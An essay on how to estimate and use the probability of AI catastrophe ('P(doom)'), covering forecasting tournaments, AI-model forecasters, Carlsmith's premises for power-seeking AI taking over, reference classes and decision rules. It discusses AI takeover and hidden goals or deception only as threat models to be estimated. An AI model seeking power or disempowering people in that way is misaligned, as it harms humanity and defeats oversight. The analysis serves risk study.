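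In the tournament, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower risks. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at a median of 0.24%, against 3% for the experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is weak evidence that better forecasters are less worried, because the top fifth of the experts was five people, and the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. The superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

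### Questions that come due sooner

Another substitute is to find questions that resolve sooner and whose answers bear on the long-term one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and produced 75 such questions.

Suppose a forecaster's P(doom) is 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030, and says her P(doom) would rise to 22% if it does and fall to 7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, since $0.2 \times 22\% + 0.8 \times 7\% = 10\%$. In 2030 other people can score her 20% and hold her to the change she promised. But the 22% and the 7% are still forecasts of doom, which nobody can score, so the link from the warning sign to catastrophe stays untested. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) uses the phrase "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" for this difficulty.

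By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants had underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

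The forecasters greatly overestimated progress on capturing carbon dioxide from the air and on making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which deals with the vagueness of the term by relying on his judgment.

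A more recent check had a similar result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was a bolder forecast than most, but AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

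The cautious forecasters were right about the economy, though. Todd agreed with most of them that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on growth or employment, and so far it hasn't. This makes it harder to treat a forecaster's record on benchmarks as a record on AI's consequences. The benchmark misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because benchmarks tend to rise together and a person who misjudged the general trend would get many of them wrong at once. Todd says that in early 2025 he was unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, and that his forecasts often fell between the two possibilities.

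### What a record on capabilities carries over

A forecast of catastrophe from advanced AI has two parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{advanced AI in time}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{advanced AI in time}).$$

A forecaster's track record on AI capabilities mainly helps her estimate whether advanced AI will arrive by a given date. If she gave it a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and gave catastrophe a 5% chance if it did, her overall probability of catastrophe was 1%. If she then badly underestimates progress for two years and raises the 20% to 80%, her overall probability becomes 4%. The 5% might also change, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but she can't work out by how much from her record on benchmarks.

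The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to distrust their very low figures for 2030 and perhaps 2050, but a weaker reason to distrust their figures for 2100. In the 2023 study, sceptics and concerned participants already agreed that AI would very probably outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. The company leaders' good record is limited in the same way, because a person can correctly predict when a machine will arrive and still overestimate or underestimate its danger.

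### Smaller disasters

The remaining substitute is to forecast disasters that leave many people alive to assess the damage. This is part of the idea behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, launched it on 11 September 2026. The forecasters are four AI models, at launch GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the headline figure is the median of their answers. Each week, every model does its own research on the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

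A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population. The models also forecast the chance that AI disempowers humanity, and the total harm from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI at several lower levels. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so a costly enough cyberattack could reach it without killing anybody. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets out the first results, together with overall figures from the institute's panel of human experts:

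| Period | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, human experts | Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% |

For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford gives less than 5% for the same date, a figure that may come from a later week. The models also forecast how capable the best AI will be in six months. Given a result at the upper end of each model's own forecast range, the predicted chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

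There is some reason to take AI forecasters seriously, since a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. But Alexander points out that ForecastBench uses ordinary questions, and that nobody yet knows how quickly the models' accuracy falls on stranger ones. When the institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. Both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of each gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. And models that search the web will find other people's P(doom) figures, so their agreement with human forecasters isn't independent support.

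We will be able to score forecasts for the lower thresholds, perhaps quite soon. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel think a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is more likely than not by 2050, and they give even odds that such a disaster, if it happens, will come by 2035. But it is hard to extrapolate from disasters of that size to a catastrophe. Suppose AI causes one disaster with at least a thousand deaths every decade. The death toll would have to increase tenfold almost six times to reach a tenth of humanity. If each tenfold increase makes disasters three times rarer, a catastrophe comes about once in 6,500 years, but if it makes them ten times rarer, a catastrophe comes once in eight million years. We couldn't tell which rate is right from a few decades of small disasters, and neither estimate accounts for an AI takeover, which might happen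 without a series of smaller accidents first.

A small disaster might lower the risk of a large one. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before deaths reached 10% of the population. Two people could therefore both forecast the small disaster correctly and then revise P(doom) in opposite directions.

### Design documents

Some critics think such forecasts lend false authority to a story. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares AI forecasts with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1970s study that used a computer model to predict collapse from population growth. He argues that charts and simulations make a prediction look objective and exclude people without the approved expertise from decisions that affect them. He also discounts successful predictions about AI. He calls scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of a very fast path to superintelligence,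 "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they intend to build, and companies then spend enormous sums building it.

This is a good explanation of why company leaders have predicted capabilities better than superforecasters have. Todd finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and the explanation is a reason to give its authors less credit for foresight. But plans often fail, so correctly saying that this one would succeed is still a forecast. The argument also applies much less well to doom than to capabilities. Recht says the companies want a machine god that will either kill us or keep us as pets, but their researchers who quote a P(doom) are mostly describing a way the plan could go wrong. Companies can raise a benchmark score by spending money on it, but that spending doesn't make an accident more likely in the same direct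 way.

Defenders of P(doom) answer more generally that a claim can be true or false even if no one can ever check it. The number of people who slept in Paris on 3 March 1250 was either odd or even. Nobody will find out which, but a credence of one half in each is sensible. A forecast can also guide a decision without ever being scored. The crew of a ship far from land must judge which of two routes is more likely to sink it, even though they could not score their forecast if they drowned.

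I find no way around that answer as far as it goes, but it only defends having a credence.

Scores would help a listener decide whether to believe 0.12% or 20%, and they would also give forecasters a reason to be careful. When nobody keeps score, other rewards shape the forecasts. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the things people get from predictions. He also retells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer and first asked the man to predict when he himself would die. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him live.

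## Whether the evidence fixes any number

Nobody can score a P(doom) in time to use the result, but the person who gives it can still say what it rests on. As Grey and Segerie note, there is no standard method for calculating the number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should ignore it. The two Princeton computer scientists argue roughly as follows:

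1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs.
2. If the justification is a probability, the forecaster must be able to explain where it came from.
3. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, with a model of how the event would happen, or with a proven record of good judgement.
4. For extinction by AI, all three are missing.

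They accept that a one-off event can in principle have a probability, and they do not object to such forecasts in research or private business. They object when, for example, a government stops companies from releasing AI models openly because somebody put the probability of extinction at 10%.

The premise about freedom, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to place the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, is less neutral than it looks. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development would increase it, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it probably would. A company that builds superintelligence also exposes billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. A government that allows this relies on the belief that the danger is small, which many reasonable people reject. The premise is a good reason to demand evidence from both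 sides, but it doesn't settle what to do when neither side has much.

To examine what a track record can show about rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything with one who is just as good except that she never goes below 1%. They calculate that reliably telling the two apart by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts. Checking how often the second forecaster's 1% forecasts come true would take far fewer. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, those events happen only half as often as she predicts, and a couple of thousand such forecasts would reveal the error. But those would be forecasts of ordinary rare events, and nobody knows whether skill at forecasting those carries over to extinction.

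### Past cases

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any past events are similar enough to extinction by AI, though they call this a matter of degree. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. They say none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

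Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried the method anyway. He gathered several reference classes and worked out how often something comparable to extinction happened in each. His weighted averages for a fifty-year period differ enormously:

| AI compared with | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A newly dominant species | Another species dies out | 6.69% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Humans die out | 3.94% |
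| Consumer products | Serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | One kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, bioweapons and other known threats | Humans die out | 0.005% |

His starting probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes.

Even a single class leaves a lot of room for choice. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero, and Freitas-Groff used a standard correction that gives an event a small probability even if it has never occurred. After $n$ cases without an extinction, the estimate for the next case is

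$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

The same history of threatening inventions gives about 6% if we sort it into seven broad categories and 0.6% if we count 81 separate inventions. These results are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range for this class. Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that this dependence on classification affects credences as much as frequencies, because anyone who assigns a probability to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is.

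Critics call the result "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person has to rely on. A high estimate relies on the comparison with a new species, and a very low one on the comparison with asteroids. This helps, but whether AI is more like a species or a product is much the same question people were arguing about before anyone counted past cases.

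The figures give some reason to doubt extreme views. Moving from 4% to 90% requires evidence that is about 200 times likelier if doom is coming than if it isn't. The definition also affects the estimate. Freitas-Groff's estimates for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control run from 5% to 60%, and he thinks the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, should lie between those figures and the ones for extinction.

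### Carlsmith's six premises

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, describes a stricter view that would rule out even the asteroid estimate, because it holds that a valid probability needs both earlier occurrences and a known mechanism.

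No theory lets us calculate the probability of an AI takeover the way orbital mechanics lets us calculate the probability of an asteroid impact. The nearest thing is a set of theorems meant to show that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Even a sound theorem about what agents tend to do wouldn't give the probability that real AI agents will take over.

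In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table compares his figures with those of Nate Soares of MIRI, who reviewed the report, and with the combined figures that a group of superforecasters had reached by May 2023.

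| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
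| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5.1%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

For Carlsmith the sum is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051.$$

Changing one premise changes the total in the same proportion. Raising the third premise from 40% to 50% raises the total by a quarter, to 6.4%. Someone who has watched AI progress since 2021 and now puts the first premise at 95%, with the others unchanged, gets 7.5%. Small changes to several premises compound. The total is 12.7% if every premise goes up by ten percentage points (with the last one stopping at 100%), and 1.6% if every premise goes down by ten. Few people could credibly claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten points.

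Carlsmith reported that his own low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising the third premise to 60% and the fifth to 55% would be enough to produce that increase.

His 5% is also a lower bound, because AI could cause an existential catastrophe in a way that breaks one of the premises. Sienicki and Sienicki give a tidy way of keeping track. If $E$ is an existential outcome, $C$ a particular catastrophe, and $Q$ the chance that humanity avoids every existential outcome once $C$ has happened, then

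$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C).$$

If $C$ is Carlsmith's trillion dollars of damage, his figures give $P(C) = 13.5\%$ and $1-Q = 38\%$, whose product is again 5.1%. A slow loss of human influence without such a disaster belongs in the last term, and his chain leaves it out.

The chain is more useful for finding disagreements than for producing a total. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%). Their total was still far lower, because they gave the last three premises a combined probability about a fiftieth of his. Part of that gap comes from the premise that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, to which Carlsmith gave 95% and the superforecasters only 40%. That disagreement is mostly about values or the meaning of "existential catastrophe" rather than about AI.

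The most extreme reviewers were much further apart than that. Thorstad's probabilities multiplied to about one in five million, largely because he put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. Soares's estimate was more than three million times as high.

### Do long chains give low answers?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, attributes much of Carlsmith's low total to the method of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. A person who wants to seem reasonable tends to give each step something like 50%. Multiplying six such steps gives 1.6%, and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

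The mistake behind it is a failure to update. Suppose there are three steps to disaster, and that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, 10%. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. But the right answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 36.5\%.$$

If the first step has gone wrong, control is probably hard, so the next step should get a probability of 82% and the one after that 89%. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to include this adjustment, but it takes effort to imagine a world where the earlier premises are true and work out what else would be true there.

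Soares also points out that the bias depends on which outcome is assumed to require several conditions. If humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently, then moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without needing all three. He also thinks some arguments do require many things to be true, and that their probabilities should then be multiplied, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He had also tried a version with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This match is weaker support than it looks, because he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.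 Soares tried both versions and got 69% with six premises and 77% with three.

The superforecasters' figures give the objection some support. Their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their six answers. Some of that difference may be an artefact, because the product of the median answers needn't equal the median of each forecaster's product. On this evidence the bias is probably real, but a factor of five is too small to explain the difference between 0.2% and 69%.

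According to *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, many people who expect disaster base that belief on many separate lines of evidence, which differ from person to person, rather than on multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. This protects them from the multi-stage fallacy but makes their estimates harder for others to check.

### Rival theories and their starting points

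More evidence would normally settle a disagreement like this, but it may not if unprecedented catastrophes have "non-canonical" probabilities, as was argued in February 2026. A probability is canonical in this sense if every reasonable scientific theory would lead to about the same figure, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because, even if astronomers start with different guesses, each new observation of an orbit brings their estimates closer together.

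With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. In one picture, which the argument illustrates with Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, building superintelligence is like steering an asteroid towards the Earth, and disaster is what happens unless somebody does something extraordinary. In another, which it illustrates with Nick Bostrom's, superintelligence is like a risky operation for a patient who will otherwise die. Call the theories on which doom is likely $H$ and those on which it is unlikely $L$. By Bayes' rule, evidence $E$ changes the odds between them like this:

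$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid L)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the starting odds, and a common rule for choosing them is to favour simpler theories. But simplicity depends on the concepts a person starts with, much as a program can be short in one programming language and long in another. The second fraction is the factor by which the evidence changes those odds. If both kinds of theory predict the world we have seen so far equally well, it equals 1, and each person's odds stay the same.

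Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose doom has a 90% chance if $H$ is right and a 1% chance if $L$ is right. One ideal reasoner finds $H$ simpler and starts at 32 to 1 in its favour. Another finds $L$ simpler and starts at 32 to 1 in favour of $L$. Their P(doom)s are 87% and 4%. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely under $L$ as under $H$. Their P(doom)s fall to about 80% and 2%, and neither reasoner has made a mistake.

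New evidence may even widen the gap between two people's estimates of P(doom). If an AI system finds a great many security flaws in software, one person might raise their estimate because they think the system could break into anything, while the other lowers theirs because they expect the flaws to be patched.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the evidence barely discriminates between rival theories. If training easily produces hidden goals, laboratory tests should find more deception than if it rarely does. The argument's author accepts that such evidence would help, and recommends that rival camps agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own, and on what it would mean. But the best such question from the 2023 study of sceptics and concerned participants would have closed only about 5% of the gap between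 a typical pair. So the argument seems roughly right about the present, but it doesn't show that this has to last.

The argument also limits how far two ideal reasoners can disagree, and that limit depends on how much it takes to translate one theory's concepts into the other's. The evidence supports a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. This range differs from the one that comes from a vague word like "doom", because more evidence about AI should eventually narrow a range that comes from ignorance but can't settle what a word means.

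### Numbers without frequencies

*Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes a conversation that follows almost any controversial forecast, in which Alice says that something is 20% likely and Bob tells her she made the number up. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks Bob's objection is misplaced. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) imagines experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and report that it is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, so a client would have to ask what they meant. If they said 5%, the client would know, and might plan differently than if they had said 25%.

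Alexander also denies that a probability shows how much the speaker knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin biased in an unknown direction both have a 50% chance of landing heads. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask. If critics insist that a number not based on a frequency isn't a probability, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 was 20%.

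The coin example supports his point about meaning, but it also shows why it matters to a listener how readily a forecaster would revise a probability. Before any tosses, someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who thinks every bias is equally likely should both give heads a 50% chance. After ten heads in a row, the first should still say 50%, but the second should say about 92%. Two people who both give doom a 10% chance could likewise react very differently to the same news.

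Alexander's treatment of ignorance is less convincing. He says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are showing that they do know something, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attack the 50% starting point. One difficulty is that the figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets a probability of one half if the options are "extinction or not", but one third if they are "extinction, disempowerment or a good future".

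Cosmos Institute answers the "shmrobability" move with a dilemma. If the number is a rough guide, people should stop multiplying it by the value of the whole future. If it is a serious input to policy, it must meet the standards for policy inputs. The institute appeals to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where they can't. The dilemma is too simple, because a rough number can be good enough for one decision but not for another.

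### When a range settles a decision

Suppose the evidence only narrows the probability of doom, $p$, to between 1% and 50%. Suppose also that doom is a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution halves the risk but brings a certain loss of $c$ units. The expected loss is $100p$ without the precaution and $c + 50p$ with it, so the precaution is worth taking whenever $p$ exceeds $c/50$.

| Choice | Expected loss if $p$ = 1% | Expected loss if $p$ = 50% | Worth buying if $p$ is above |
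|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 1 | 50 | – |
| Precaution costing 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.2 | 0.4% |
| Precaution costing 10 | 10.5 | 35 | 20% |
| Precaution costing 30 | 30.5 | 55 | 60% |

Everyone in the range should buy the cheap precaution and turn down the one that costs 30, so they don't need to agree on P(doom) to decide about those two. But the precaution that costs 10 is a bad buy at 1% and a good one at 50%, so more research would be worth paying for if it could show whether P(doom) is above or below 20%.

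If a decision can't wait, the decision-maker has to choose a rule for handling the range, and the evidence about AI doesn't determine which one. The ordinary midpoint of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, which favours buying. The midpoint on a scale where every doubling counts equally is about 7%, which favours not buying. Someone who wants to minimise the most she could lose by choosing wrongly would buy, since buying wastes at most 9.5 units, while not buying forgoes at most 15.

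Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That test is stricter than the table, and the cheap precaution fails it unless it has some other benefit. They are also wary of the 100-unit loss. If extinction counts as an almost infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, the threshold falls to nearly zero and any precaution that works at all is worth any cost, which they compare to Pascal's wager. In that case P(doom) hardly matters either, and the argument is about whether a given policy lowers the risk.

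What people value can move the threshold more than any plausible evidence moves the probability. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of immediate extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in exchange for AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If $W_0$ is the value of the future without such AI and $W_A$ its value if all goes well, the planner should accept a risk of up to

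$$1 - \frac{W_0}{W_A}.$$

If future welfare is discounted at 3% a year, the risk a planner would accept depends almost entirely on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is about 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. The limit drops so steeply because, when risk aversion is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make life, and people who are already fairly well off have little left to gain. An estimate of "between 1% and 50%" is therefore precise enough for a planner at 1.5 to decide against building the AI, while a planner at 1 would accept nearly any risk in that range.

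*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two states that have agreed not to race for advanced AI. Counting a kept agreement as 1, victory in a race as 1.5, and defeat or doom as 0 reproduces its figures. A state gains by breaking the agreement only if

$$(1-p) \times w \times 1.5 > 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability of doom in a race and $w$ the state's chance of winning if doom doesn't come. With $p$ at 5%, the state must be at least 70% sure of winning, and with $p$ at 10%, 74%. A state that thinks its chances are even should keep the agreement anywhere between 1% and 50%. One that is 80% sure of winning should keep it only if $p$ is above about 17%, so for that state the range settles nothing.

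### The number as a signal

People also use P(doom) to learn about the person they are talking to. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, asks his guests for theirs. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes putting the same question to people who work on AI at leading companies. An answer of 80% means they and the author agree on the danger and can talk about what to do, while an answer below 1% suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments. The natural next question is "Why?", and the reasons matter much more than the number. The author thinks the number has little use between people who already know the subject, and calls their own estimate of 80% badly calibrated.

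The number needn't be accurate for this purpose. A commenter under the post observed that one quick question separates people below 1%, around 20% and above 90%, and that these groups want different things. But the question only works if the listener interprets the answer correctly. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction by 2100 at 0.38% after months of reading and argument, and the author's rule would have classified them as people who probably hadn't heard the case.

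Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would want a number about a thousand times lower before using that word. Like Isaac King, they also suspect that people's P(doom) has become a way to show which group they belong to, which would make it better evidence of their social circle than of the risk.

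Alexander compares quoting a scientist's P(doom) to saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, but from each the listener learns that an expert has looked at the arguments and found them persuasive. The comparison holds for the claim that several leading AI scientists take extinction seriously, which is true and worth knowing, but not for the number. Climatologists largely agree with one another, whereas a listener who hears 20% from one AI scientist could have heard less than 1% from another.

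Cosmos Institute points out that governments prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible measures, and decide in advance which observed harms would trigger stronger ones. Someone still has to judge how much to spend on all this, and will do so using some rough idea of the risk. Stating that idea as a range, and giving the reasons for it, at least lets other people see which end of the range the decision depends on.

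## Forecasting the Industrial Revolution from 1500

Anyone who states a P(doom), even as a wide range, assumes that she can say what she is forecasting. One argument against this assumption starts with a well-read Venetian merchant in 1500 who is asked for the probability that the Industrial Revolution will end badly. He would have to ask what the Industrial Revolution was, and the explanation would be full of words he didn't know. According to this argument, we are in the same position when someone asks us for the probability of AI doom.

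Nobody seems to have published the comparison in quite this form, but the closest published arguments are about control. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *AI Risk Again* that people in 1500 could do little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. He had made the same point about the year 1000 in *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022), using cars and international courts as examples. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018) doubted that even an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to make industry go well in a way that would foreseeably matter today.

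However, people can predict events they can't control, as astronomers do with eclipses. The claim that the merchant couldn't have had a sensible probability therefore needs a separate argument.

### What the merchant lacked

The argument has four premises:

1. He lacked the concepts. Venice had one of the largest shipyards in Europe, but nobody there had heard of steam power, economic growth or industrial war.
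2. He lacked the mechanism. He couldn't have traced a path from the mines and workshops he knew to railways, cities of ten million people and the trenches of 1916.
3. He would have judged the result by values that the change itself went on to alter.
4. AI leaves us in the same position in all these ways.

If all four are true, a P(doom) tells a listener no more than the merchant's number would have.

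The premise about values is easy to underrate. A devout merchant in 1500 might have cared most about whether people would die in the true faith. If someone had told him that by 2000 nearly all European children would live to grow up, but heretics would go unpunished and few people in many countries would go to church, he could reasonably have called that a catastrophe. Most people in those countries would disagree, partly because they grew up in the society that industry helped to make. When a definition of doom rests on values, people with different values can disagree about whether an outcome counts. A long forecast makes this problem worse, because the values may change before anyone applies them.

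Even with hindsight, people disagree about how the Industrial Revolution turned out. Muehlhauser compared human well-being before and after it and found no other transition in recorded history of remotely similar magnitude. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* accepts the long-run gains but argues that factory deaths, pollution and disease left most of the people immediately affected worse off, and that the bad period lasted close to a century. One commenter replied that big cities had been deadly since Roman times and poor children had always worked, so some of this misery predated industrialisation. Naudé argues in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that the revolution began a terminal phase of human existence, which might end within 900 years, and on that view it is too early to judge the outcome.

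"Ended badly" fails Howard's clarity test even with five centuries of hindsight, because the clairvoyant would have to ask by what date, for whom and by whose standards.

### What someone could have asked in 1500

The merchant could have understood some other questions perfectly well. In the table, the historical figures are rough estimates.

| Question | Could someone have asked it in 1500? | What happened |
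|---|---|---|
| How many people will be alive in 2000? | Yes | About 6.1 billion, up from roughly half a billion |
| How many people will die of famine between 1900 and 2000? | Yes | More than 70 million |
| How many Taíno, the native people of Hispaniola, will live on the island in 1550? | Yes | Perhaps a few hundred |
| Of every 100 children born in London in 2000, how many will die before they are six? | Yes | Fewer than one |
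| Will anybody be alive in 2000? | Yes | Yes |
| How much will burning coal and oil warm the planet? | No | More than 1°C so far |
| How much will output per person grow? | No | More than tenfold worldwide |
| How many people would a nuclear war kill? | No | Nobody knows |

The merchant could have understood a question and still answered it badly. If he had known that the world's population was growing by about 0.1% a year and projected that rate forward, he would have predicted about 800 million people for 2000, roughly an eighth of the true number. He would probably have done even worse on child deaths, since a large share of children everywhere had always died. But these would have been ordinary mistakes about clear questions, and anyone could later have checked how wrong he was.

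The Taíno case is the most useful one for thinking about doom. Columbus reached Hispaniola in 1492, and by 1500 its people were dying in large numbers from violence, hunger, forced labour and disease. A Taíno woman who had watched those eight years had good reason to think that nearly everyone she knew would be dead within fifty years, even without knowing what would kill them. The Taíno had no concept of a virus, and smallpox, which killed many of the survivors, didn't arrive until 1518. In the 1540s the Spanish chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo doubted that 500 were left. The wording of the forecast still matters, because many people in the Caribbean today have Taíno ancestors, so "How many Taíno will live on the island?" has a clearer answer than "Will the Taíno die out?"

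This conquest came long before the steam engine, but Tasmania offers a case from the industrial age. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British settled in 1803. By 1847 only 47 remained in the government's settlement, though others had families on nearby islands and have descendants today. An Aboriginal Tasmanian could have asked how many of her people would be alive in 1850 without knowing anything about the cotton trade or British industry. But she and a mill owner's grandchildren would have disagreed about whether industrialisation had "gone well".

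The question "Will anybody be alive in 2000?" is as clear as the question about the Taíno. The merchant would have understood it as we do, though he would have had religious reasons for his probability that we may find weak. Christians in 1500 knew the story of a flood that left eight people alive, and many of them expected the world to end soon. Botticelli wrote on a painting he finished around then that Italy was living through the troubles foretold in the Book of Revelation.

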